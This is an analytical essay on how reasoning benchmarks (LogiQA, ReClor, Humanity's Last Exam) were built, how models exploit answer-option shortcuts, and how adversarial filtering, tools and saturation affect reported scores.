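But the calculation assumes that the four runs guess independently, and they probably don't. They share a model and a set of training questions, so they tend to learn the same patterns. A model that had learned to choose the option with the most commas would get the same 250 or so of the 1,000 questions right in every run, even if commas had nothing to do with the right answer. None of the five real models got that many right in all four runs, so the size of the EASY set is not good evidence that its questions are biased.

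The average scores are better evidence. After correction for blind guessing, a score of 43% means that each of these models could work out roughly a quarter of ReClor's answers from the options ((43 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.24). Different models may have solved different questions, so the number that at least one of them could solve is probably higher, but it could still be well below 440.

### Scores on EASY and HARD

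Yu and colleagues also tested larger versions of three of the models and gave some of them more of the input. The table compares RoBERTa-large, the best of them, with fastText, a simple word-based program, and with ten graduate students.

| Solver | Input | All 1,000 | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | question and options | 45.8% | 72.0% | 25.2% |
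| RoBERTa-large | everything | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, first trained on RACE | everything | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| fastText | everything | 30.8% | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| Graduate students (100 questions) | everything | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Given the passage, question and options, RoBERTa-large scored 75.5% on EASY and 40.0% on HARD. The students did better on HARD than on EASY. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models were good at exploiting biases in the dataset but far from capable of real logical reasoning.

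The comparison with the students is weak because each of them answered only ten questions. The percentages fit 24 right answers out of 42 on EASY and 39 out of 58 on HARD. With so few questions, a gap of ten points could easily be luck, and Yu and colleagues treat the two scores as roughly equal. The 63% average is also uncertain by nearly ten points either way, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa-large beat the students after its training on RACE. The paper's 100% "ceiling" for human performance is an assumption rather than a measurement.

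Paid workers did much better than the students in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023). Three workers answered each of 943 ReClor questions, and the majority answer was right 91.5% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the students' average of 63%, because the workers had first passed a test on ReClor questions and a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. Still, it suggests that the questions are clearer than the students' average implies.

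Training on RACE raised RoBERTa-large's HARD score by 14 points, while similar training didn't help on LogiQA. Yu and colleagues found that XLNet-large's gains from RACE on HARD were concentrated in questions that take less reasoning, such as finding an argument's main point. So some of the difficulty of HARD questions was ordinary reading. Without RACE, the three large models did particularly badly on HARD questions about strengthening an argument, weakening it, or explaining the role of one of its statements.

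### What a low score on HARD means

One weakness in inferring a lack of reasoning from HARD scores is that Yu and colleagues defined HARD by what models got wrong. If we remove the 250 questions that the comma-counting model happens to answer correctly, it will get all of the remaining 750 wrong, even though they are no harder than the others.

The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa scored 21.3%, 24.6% and 22.5% on HARD from the options alone, all below the 25% expected if the questions contained no clues. This suggests that some HARD questions contain clues that point to a wrong option, though the effect is mild. With 560 questions, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, and only BERT's score falls outside it. These large versions were not used in the filtering, but they are closely related to models that were.

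The same clues can mislead a model even when it has the passage. RoBERTa-large's 40.0% on HARD therefore probably understates its reasoning ability, and its 75.5% on EASY overstates it. Adding the passage and question raised the model's HARD score by 17.5 points over the options alone, compared with 6 points on EASY. Yu and colleagues describe performance on HARD as near random guessing, which is fair for GPT (23.8%) and GPT-2 (27.0%) but not for RoBERTa-large.

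Keeping only the questions that models fail has caused similar problems on other benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many weak classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few were left to remove. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

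Stronger filters produced harder test sets, as intended. But when a model was tested on a set that its own base model had filtered, it nearly always dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model had done the filtering. On the two benchmarks where Phang and colleagues could check, the questions left after filtering were the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most. They advise researchers not to measure the difficulty of a filtered test with the models that filtered it.

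ReClor's filter is gentler than theirs because its models were given only the options. It removes questions that a model can solve without the passage and keeps any that a model can solve only by reading it. There is also some independent evidence that the split reflects a real difference between the questions. FastText, which does little more than match words, was not used in the filtering, yet it scored 40.2% on EASY and 23.4% on HARD. So at least some EASY questions contain surface clues that even a simple model can use.

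The EASY and HARD labels are best read as describing each group of questions on average, though later researchers have sometimes taken them more literally. For example, *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) describes the HARD questions as "unbiased" and able to fully evaluate logical reasoning.

### Is choosing the most plausible option a shortcut?

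Without the passage, RoBERTa-large kept 0.68 of its above-chance score on ReClor, while RoBERTa kept 0.38 on LogiQA. ReClor's answers seem easier to guess from the options, possibly because its options contain more of the argument.

One question concerns a resort that planted fruit trees to attract birds, hoping they would eat the local mosquitoes. The birds ate plenty of mosquitoes, but mosquito numbers rose, and the solver must explain why. One option is that most of the bird species the trees attracted didn't eat mosquitoes, and another, nearly the same, is that the most numerous species didn't. A third is that mosquito numbers rise and fall in cycles. The fourth, which is correct, is that the birds ate many more of the insects that prey on mosquitoes than they did mosquitoes.

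Someone who saw only these options might reason that the first two can't both be right, so probably neither is. The fourth suggests that the birds made things worse, which would need explaining. This gives the right answer without the passage, using some exam technique and some real causal reasoning. If the five models had consistently answered such a question correctly from the options alone, Yu and colleagues would have counted it as biased.

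Yu and colleagues' models had trained on thousands of ReClor questions, so they could have learned quirks peculiar to the exam writers. Kawabata and Sugawara tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, without that training. Given the question and options but not the passage, it scored 41.0% with only an instruction and 42.5% with five worked examples. With the passage, it scored about 64% and 72%. These questions come from ReClor's training set, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. But InstructGPT did about as well without the passage as the trained models did, which suggests that much of the guessing relies on general plausibility rather than the exam writers' quirks.

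A solver can't answer every question by plausibility alone, however. Kawabata and Sugawara asked workers to explain why each option was right or wrong, and turned their reasons into 3,003 follow-up questions. On questions about why the right option was right, the best model score was 90.0%, close to the human score of 93.0%. On questions about why a wrong option was wrong, the best model score was 59.1%, against 78.9% for people.

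The follow-up questions about wrong options contain awkward negatives, so Kawabata and Sugawara also gave InstructGPT an option and asked it to pick the matching reason from four. It chose correctly for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones. This gap fits a model that recognises good answers without working through the wrong ones, though the models tested date from 2022 and 2023 and the gap may well have closed since.

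### How language models answer without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three other benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always chooses the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may have given the answers away.

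They tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the answers. They showed each model the question with four copies of the correct answer as its options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do better than chance. They also tried leaving the options blank or removing them. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This is evidence against exact memorization but not against looser kinds.

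The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. To test this, they showed a model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They then calculated the score the model would get by guessing among the options it had accepted. For example, it scored 1/2 if it accepted the right answer and one other, and 0 if it rejected the right answer. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so the models must have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time.

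The third explanation was that a model guesses the missing question and answers it. This was checked on 43 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, wrote an answerable question and then chose the right option. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the real one.

The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps models answer from the options alone. Across 12 recent models and three benchmarks, reasoning before answering improved scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, and in 15 when they had only the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score only slightly. The options-only gains were smaller than expected if reasoning models were mainly getting better at exploiting the options.

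In their written reasoning, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common and guessed the question. They also used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. They used these tricks less often when they got the answer right.

A model can sometimes guess the right answer without seeing the question, and changing the options can prevent this. In one case, the hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

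*BenchMarker* turns this distinction into a rule. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they guess from those options doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%. If it had a similar effect on ReClor, most of the EASY questions would be less suspect than Yu and colleagues thought.

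But a model can also guess a hidden question correctly because it has seen it before. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 current models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the options alone, and models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the ordinary test. The study treats reconstruction as a possible sign that the models already know the benchmarks. The *BenchMarker* rule would count the reconstructed questions as free of shortcuts.

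None of these studies of newer models included ReClor. It would make a good test of memorization, because its options often leave out most of the passage. Nobody could tell from the four options in the question about laws that the argument was about laws and happiness. If a model given only those options reconstructed the argument, it would almost certainly have memorized it.

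## How was Humanity's Last Exam made, and how much of it is reasoning?

LogiQA and ReClor reuse questions that examiners wrote for people. People writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam knew from the start that a question would count only if leading language models got it wrong. Two American organisations ran the project, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. By then the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a broad test of college subjects, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built a harder test. *Nature* published a revised account as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

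### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a detailed explanation of the solution. The answer had to be short and beyond dispute, so the organisers refused open-ended questions and matters of opinion.

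Contributors first had to test their questions on current models. They tested text-only questions on GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and questions with images on the four of these that could read images. An exact-match question, which is answered with a short text or number rather than a choice from options, passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

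The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them produced a question that the models failed to answer. In the other four fifths, the models presumably knew or worked out the answer. Some attempts were probably second tries. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding options.

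Reviewers with graduate degrees read the questions that the models had failed to answer correctly, because a question can confuse a model without testing anything advanced. In the first of two rounds, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and suggestions for improvement. In the second, the organisers and the most careful reviewers chose the questions to include. The scoring guide set a low grade for easy questions that models happened to get wrong and for artificially difficult ones, such as a huge calculation that is hard only without a calculator.

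The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes and told reviewers not to worry about checking an answer if that would take longer than five. Reviewers could judge in that time whether a question suited the exam, but not always whether its answer was right, and some wrong answers got through.

The *Nature* version shows about 6,000 candidates left at a later stage, of which 2,500 became the public exam. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that do suspiciously better on the public questions. An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a larger public set of 3,000 questions. After the release, the organisers removed questions that had errors or were easy to find on the web, and Scale AI reports that they replaced some of these from a backup pool.

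About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest are exact-match. Around 14% require understanding an image as well as text. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%.

With this mix of subjects, a model can raise its overall score a lot by getting better at mathematics alone. In the first tests on the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% and its o1 scored 7.8%. Nearly all of o3-mini's lead came from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%). In the humanities, o3-mini scored lower than o1 (5.2% against 8.8%).

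### What filtering does to a first score

The table gives the first published scores. The calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so 0 would be perfect.

| Model | Used to filter the questions? | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88 |
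| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | no | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text only) | no | 13.4% | 80 |

Guessing blindly on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score at most 0.24 × 20% = 4.8% on average. Four of the eight models scored lower, though not because they knew less than a blind guesser. Three of them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been used to filter the questions, which removed most of those they could answer and kept the ones where something led them to a wrong option. Grok 2 had not been used as a filter, but it probably shared many of their gaps.

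The filtering models still scored above zero. This can happen because models don't always give the same answer twice, so a model may miss a question during filtering and solve it later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model never solves 90 out of 100 questions and solves each of the other ten half the time. On the first run it gets about five right, and the filter removes them. On a second run over the remaining 95, it should get two or three right, an average of about 2.6%, without having improved.

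The organisers kept questions that models solved on some runs but not others, instead of running each model many times and removing every question it ever solved. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress."

Sampling error is another reason for caution. The *Nature* version gives margins of error of ±0.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, larger than the half-point gap between their scores.

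A new model can also gain a point or two because its weaknesses differ from those of the models used to filter the questions. Phang and colleagues (not to be confused with Phan) found that models used for filtering dropped in rank. This may have put o1 at a disadvantage to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were not used. But Grok 2 was not used either and still came second from last, so filtering explains only some of the order.

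The calibration errors need the same care. Phan and colleagues take them as a sign that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them, but selecting questions that a model gets wrong makes any model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, so its confidence is justified. If a filter removes those 90 questions, the model is still 90% sure of its answers to the remaining ten, and all of them are wrong. Models that weren't used in the filter also had large calibration errors, but the filter probably removed many of the questions they could answer too.

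A low score also cannot show how far the models were behind people. Phan and colleagues write of a gap between the models and "the expert human frontier", but they report no human score. Each question's author claimed to be able to answer it, but no single person could be expected to do well across more than a hundred subjects.

### Two counters on a graph

One of the published sample questions, from a contributor at Queen Mary University of London, is about a random process on a graph, meaning a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them.

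A white counter and a black counter start at the two ends of a line in a graph. At each step, a coin toss decides which counter moves. That counter goes to a random neighbour of the *other* counter's point, possibly the point it just left, so the two are always at opposite ends of a line. The solver must find the kind of graph on which this process always settles into a single long-run pattern, with every such placement equally likely.

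The options use four terms. A graph is *connected* if the lines lead from any point to any other. It is *bipartite* if someone could colour the points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. In a *regular* graph all points have the same number of neighbours, and in a *cubic* graph that number is three. The options are:

- all non-bipartite regular graphs
- all connected cubic graphs
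- all connected graphs
- all connected non-bipartite graphs
- all connected bipartite graphs

The answer takes several steps:

1. Suppose the black counter stays at a point with *d* neighbours while the white one moves from *y* to *z*. The coin picks white half the time, and *z* is one of *d* possible destinations, so the probability of the move is 1/(2*d*).
2. The reverse move, from *z* back to *y*, has the same probability, because the black counter has not moved and its point still has *d* neighbours.
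3. Every move is therefore as likely as its reverse. If all placements are equally likely now, as much probability flows out of each one as flows back in, and they stay equally likely. This holds on every graph.
4. It remains to check whether the process could settle into some other pattern instead. It could if some placements were out of reach from others, as they are when the graph is in separate pieces.
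5. Bipartite graphs have the same problem. Say white starts on red and black on green. When white moves, it goes to a neighbour of a green point, which must be red, so white stays on red for ever. The long-run pattern then depends on which colour white started on.
6. A graph that is not bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of points, where the counters can change places. On a triangle with corners A, B and C, let white start on A and black on B. White moves to C, black to A and white to B, and they have swapped.
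7. In a connected graph, the counters can travel to such a loop, swap if they need to, and go on to any other placement. Because a counter sometimes stays where it is, the process can't fall into a fixed rhythm either, so it settles.

The right option is therefore all connected non-bipartite graphs. Two separate triangles rule out the option of non-bipartite regular graphs. The corners and edges of a cube form a bipartite graph, which rules out the option of cubic graphs, and a square rules out the other two. The option with regular graphs looks like a trap for a solver who remembers the textbook case of a single wandering counter, where all points are equally likely in the long run only if the graph is regular.

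This is a good reasoning question, but a solver can skip some of the reasoning. If the option "all connected graphs" were right, the options about connected cubic, non-bipartite and bipartite graphs would be right too, so a solver can rule it out without reading the question. A solver could also reach the right answer by luck. A single counter moving at random also settles only on connected non-bipartite graphs, but for a different reason, which is that on a bipartite graph it alternates between the colours for ever. A model that has only learned to associate random walks with connected non-bipartite graphs would pick the right option without noticing that the process in the question is different.

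### A bone in a hummingbird's tail

Another sample question is about a small oval bone, found in pairs in hummingbirds' tails, that is set in the sheet of tendon where a muscle attaches. The solver must say how many paired tendons this bone supports.

Someone who has dissected a hummingbird, or read a paper by someone who has, may know the number. Others could guess from how tails move, but no chain of steps leads to the answer, and a solver who knows the fact has nothing left to work out. The answer is also probably a small whole number, so a blind guess has a fair chance of being right, even though the question counts as exact-match.

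Many questions fall somewhere between recall and reasoning. In one sample chemistry question, a long chain molecule folds up in three stages when heated, and the solver must name the type of each stage. A chemist who knows the standard rules can work this out in a short derivation by counting the electrons taking part in each ring closure. The two ends of the chain turn in the same direction with eight electrons and in opposite directions with six. But the reaction comes from well-known research on endiandric acids, so a model may recall all three stages from its training data.

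Scale AI describes the exam's purpose as testing both depth of reasoning, especially in mathematics, and breadth of knowledge. The submission rules allow questions on "highly specific topics", such as trivia, local customs and precise historical details, and reviewers were told they could accept a handful of questions about films and television. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on detective cases, lists the exam under "domain-specific reasoning", a category that covers both reasoning and the retrieval of knowledge. The exam was not designed to separate these two abilities, so its single percentage score reflects both.

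### Does a ban on searchable questions leave only reasoning?

The organisers tried to keep out questions that a solver could look up. Contributors had to write original questions, and reviewers gave a score of 0 to any they could find on the web. After the release, the organisers compared models with and without web search. If a model answered a question correctly only with search, they inspected it by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Removing these questions hardly changed the scores.

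According to the reviewers' guide, the ban covers only answers that a simple search would find, and answers that appear in research papers, journals and books are acceptable. The hummingbird question could therefore satisfy the rule even if a specialist article stated the number. The later check also used early search models, so today's models, which can search for much longer, may find answers that those models missed.

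Some contributors based questions on their own experiments, partly to test knowledge that is hard to find on the web. A solver can't look up an unpublished result and often can't deduce it either, so the best they can do is predict what the experiment probably showed. Phan and colleagues add that some writers used multiple choice because research questions rarely have one provably correct answer. The solver then has to pick the most plausible option, much as in a ReClor question about weakening an argument, which can take careful reasoning but isn't deduction.

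### Sorting the questions by hand

The most direct count of reasoning questions covers only physics and neighbouring fields such as biophysics. To test whether one model can find the mistakes in another's written reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed questions that take several steps. They started with 228 questions, removed those with images, which left 178, and then removed multiple-choice questions, which a model might answer by guessing, leaving 144.

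The team then read these 144 questions and removed those that didn't need multi-step physical reasoning, such as one about the exponents of particular terms in a little-known theory. That left 99 (69%), so about three in ten of these physics questions rested mainly on recall or something else short of a derivation.

That figure applies only to physics, which is a small part of the exam. The share is probably higher in mathematics and lower in subjects like history or classics. Telling a long recall question from a short reasoning question also takes judgement, and Yeadon himself contributed to the exam. Still, the figure comes from people who know the subject reading each question, which is better evidence than guessing from the subject labels.

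*SSE-Bio* (2026) describes a system that retrieves biomedical facts and reasons with them, and examines its failures on biomedical questions from the exam. In 31.2% of the failures, the system had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In 24.6%, it had failed to retrieve a key fact. These shares depend on the system as well as the questions. With better search, the system would fail less often for lack of facts, so a larger share of its remaining failures on the same questions would look like reasoning errors.

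Failures are also often hard to assign to one cause. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating models for scientific problems, reports reasoning errors in 92.78% of the problems the system failed and knowledge errors in 88.66%. These figures add up to 181%, so at least 81% of the failures involved both. The overlap makes sense, since a solver that lacks a fact will often substitute something false, which looks like a faulty step.

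### Separating finding from reasoning

One way around this problem is to give the same model the same question several times, with different amounts of help. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called DER2. Its questions are similar in ambition to those in Humanity's Last Exam. Doctoral students at leading Chinese universities wrote them in their own fields, using theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. They avoided experimental papers because a solver can't usually deduce the result of an experiment.

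For each question, the students listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and wrote out the steps to the answer. They also collected papers containing those concepts, and distractor papers on the same topic that didn't help. None of the papers gave the answer. The 14 models then attempted each question under four conditions, without web access.

| What the model received | What it had to do | Average score |
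|---|---|---|
| Question only | use what it knew or could work out | 55.9% |
| Question and the needed concepts | put the concepts together | 75.4% |
| Question and relevant papers | find the concepts, then use them | 62.9% |
| Question, relevant papers and distractor papers | also ignore what doesn't help | 51.2% |

The second row comes closest to testing reasoning alone. Models given every concept on the list got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and they did worse on questions that needed more concepts. Their scores fell another 12.5 points when they had to find the concepts in papers, and 11.7 more when distractor papers were added.

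Twelve of the 14 models scored lower when given all the papers than when given none. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2% from the question alone, 53.7% with all the papers and 80.9% with the concepts. Ying and colleagues think that models abandon a workable line of reasoning when given documents and then fail to build a new one from them.

Shortened inputs may explain part of the drop. Some models couldn't take in so much text, so the researchers cut long inputs, by default to the first and last 15,000 characters. Many theoretical papers are longer than that, so a model may sometimes have been marked as failing to find a concept that was in the part they removed.

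The first row is also puzzling, because these questions were filtered too. A question was accepted only if an offline model got it wrong three times in a row without the concepts, then got it right at least once and wrong at least once in three tries with them. Yet the 14 models averaged 55.9% without the concepts. Even models from DeepSeek and Doubao, two families the students had used as filters, scored between 50.6% and 57.6%.

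Luck can account for some of this, since a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Newer versions may know more, and the grading may have been more lenient than the students were. Strong models may also be able to reconstruct a missing theorem, in which case the question-only score measures reasoning as well as memory, and the first row is a poor baseline for memory alone.

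Ying and colleagues also had a model label samples of 50 wrong answers by cause. In the three conditions without a list of concepts, missing concepts and faulty reasoning each appeared in roughly 34 to 40 of the 50, so the two again overlapped heavily. Comparing the conditions is more informative than the labels, because it doesn't require deciding what caused each mistake.

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam has a written explanation of its solution, so someone could run much the same comparison by giving a model the facts in the explanation but not the steps. The hummingbird question would become trivial, because the fact is the answer. The chemistry question would get easier for a model that didn't know the rules about electrons. The graph question would stay about as hard, because the solver already has nearly all the facts it needs.

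## Why have scores risen so fast, and do longer written steps explain it?

In 2020, RoBERTa answered about 35% of LogiQA's questions correctly, and a larger version of it answered 56% of ReClor's. By 2025, QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 86% on LogiQA 2.0 and 94% on ReClor. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started far lower and have also climbed. Newer models write long chains of steps before they answer, which explains part of the rise, but much of the improvement on the two older benchmarks came before such models existed.

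### LogiQA and ReClor since 2020

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested old and new models on the same 12 logic datasets in *GLoRE*, and have since added newer models. They trained RoBERTa on the benchmarks' own training questions and gave the other models only instructions. The third column covers civil service exam questions from 2022, which the original LogiQA does not include.

| Model | LogiQA 2.0 | 2022 exam questions | ReClor |
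|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | 48.8% | 33.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 72.3% | 58.5% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 76.2% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 85.7% | 86.3% | 93.8% |

The ReClor score rose by about 39 points from RoBERTa to QwQ, and 32 of those points had been gained by GPT-4. On LogiQA 2.0, 23 of the 37 points had been gained by then. GPT-4 may have written a few lines of reasoning in its replies, but OpenAI had not trained it to write long steps before answering. So long written steps can't explain most of the rise on these two benchmarks, though they may explain the gains after GPT-4.

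Size alone doesn't explain the rise either. LLaMA and Falcon, two open models from 2023 that are hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa-base, scored 19% and 23% on LogiQA 2.0, which is below chance. Part of the problem may have been that they didn't follow the instructions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's average over the 12 datasets from 66% to 76%, so papers that use different prompts can report quite different scores for the same model.

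Some figures in the table look doubtful. RoBERTa's score on LogiQA 2.0, 48.76%, is identical to its score on an unrelated dataset in the same results, and it scored only 35.64% on the Chinese version of LogiQA 2.0. One of the two identical figures may be a copying error.

DeepSeek R1's 77.9% on ReClor is stranger, because *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports 97.8% for the same model on 633 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, one of the two exams behind ReClor. Those questions have five options and ReClor's have four, so ReClor should be easier. The two sources nearly agree on QwQ-32B (92.9% and 93.8%). DeepSeek R1's low score probably has more to do with how Liu and colleagues ran the model or read its answers than with its reasoning.

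GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on the 2022 questions than on LogiQA 2.0, while QwQ did no worse. The older questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. But RoBERTa also scored lower on the 2022 questions, which suggests that they are harder or just different.

Scores may also have risen because models know more about the world. *DivLogicEval* (2025), which introduces a logic benchmark with deliberately counterintuitive content, was a response to this worry. It argues that LogiQA and ReClor questions often require common sense as well as inference, so higher scores don't show which of the two has improved. For example, one LogiQA question asks for the best reply to a claim that microwave ovens make food unsafe, and one option is that microwaves only heat the water and do not change the food chemically. A model trained on a lot of text about microwaves has an advantage on this question.

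### The 90% score for o1

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got nine of ten LogiQA questions right in a test by Ehsan Latif and colleagues. Their preprint, *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024), lists the ten questions. Other researchers have repeated the resulting 90% figure.

With nine right out of ten, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The score of nine is also debatable, because one answer received full marks even though, according to the comment beside it, o1-preview had not picked the best argument. Two of the ten questions have the same four options, so they are probably close variants of one question. The preprint also includes a sample answer to a question outside the ten, where the model chose B but the answer key has A.

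The preprint describes the model, which scored 90%, as "closely approaching" human performance, although the students averaged 86%. Ten questions are too few to show whether the model was better than the students, worse or equal. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) later cited the 90% as a sign that benchmarks had stopped being useful, without giving the sample size. QwQ's 86% on LogiQA 2.0 is a better guide to where scores stood in 2025 because it is based on far more questions.

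### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The LSAT is now close to this point. On the April 2025 paper, released after the training cutoff of every model Ku tested, Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 each missed one. Two years earlier, GPT-4 scored 163 on the exam's scale, which has a maximum of 180. The median student admitted to Harvard Law School has a score of 174.

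*HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logic benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, was published with a test of seven older logic benchmarks, which did not include LogiQA or ReClor. The researchers gave three strong 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) the same 200 questions from each benchmark. On five of the seven, the best and worst models scored at most three points apart.

On three of those five, all the models scored 97% or more, which is saturation in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the other two are saturated. The models scored between 84.5% and 86% on FOLIO, a set of human-written premises and conclusions, and between 77.5% and 80.5% on *DivLogicEval*. A benchmark can stop separating models well below 100%, for instance because errors in its answer key limit every model's score. But 200 questions are also too few to show small differences. At 85%, the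 margin of error is about five points either way, so models that really differed by three points could easily have scored the same.

Scores on the exam questions that Liu and colleagues collected for LogiEval seem to have reached a similar plateau. In 2026, *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* tested 12 models, including several released that year, on the same 6,235 questions. The models scored between 78.5% and 83.0%, hardly above the scores Liu and colleagues reported in 2025. The paper concludes that such benchmarks "remain saturated".

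The 2026 figures are weak evidence for the plateau, though it may well be real. Claude Opus 4.6 has 79.06%, exactly the score the 2025 paper gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. Ten of the other eleven scores are multiples of half a point, such as 82.00% and 80.50%. That would be very unlikely with 6,235 questions, but it is what a sample of 200 would produce.

### Humanity's Last Exam after its launch

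The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues noted that models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks, and wrote that models could plausibly score above 50% on the exam by the end of 2025.

Models reached the forecast only with tools, and only on part of the exam. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy on the text questions, using web search and a programming tool. In August, OpenAI reported 24.8% for GPT-5 without tools. In November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.0% for Deep Think, a slower version of Gemini 3, both without tools. The Deep Think score was about nine points below the forecast.

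The gap between the two kinds of run is large. These are the developers' own figures for three models:

| Model | Without tools | With search and code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 44.4% | 51.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads without tools and Claude Opus 4.6 leads with them, so mixing the two sets of scores can make either model look better. Even without tools, the best score more than tripled in about a year, from o3-mini's 13.4% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4%.

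Tools help in two ways. Search can supply a fact, such as the number of tendons that a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, so the question no longer tests what the model knows. It may also turn up the exam's own questions. Code can do the reasoning. The harder half of *HyperLogic* has 100 puzzles with so many possible arrangements that no model can list them in its written steps, and no model scored above 16% on them without tools. When they could write and run programs, all seven models improved, by 17 to 40 points. Claude Opus 5 went from 15.6% to 55.7%.

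In those runs, a model has to translate the puzzle correctly into a program, which then tries the possibilities. The program does most of the multi-step search, and the model's part is closer to careful reading. A score with tools therefore measures a useful ability, but a different one from the ability Phan and colleagues measured in the launch paper.

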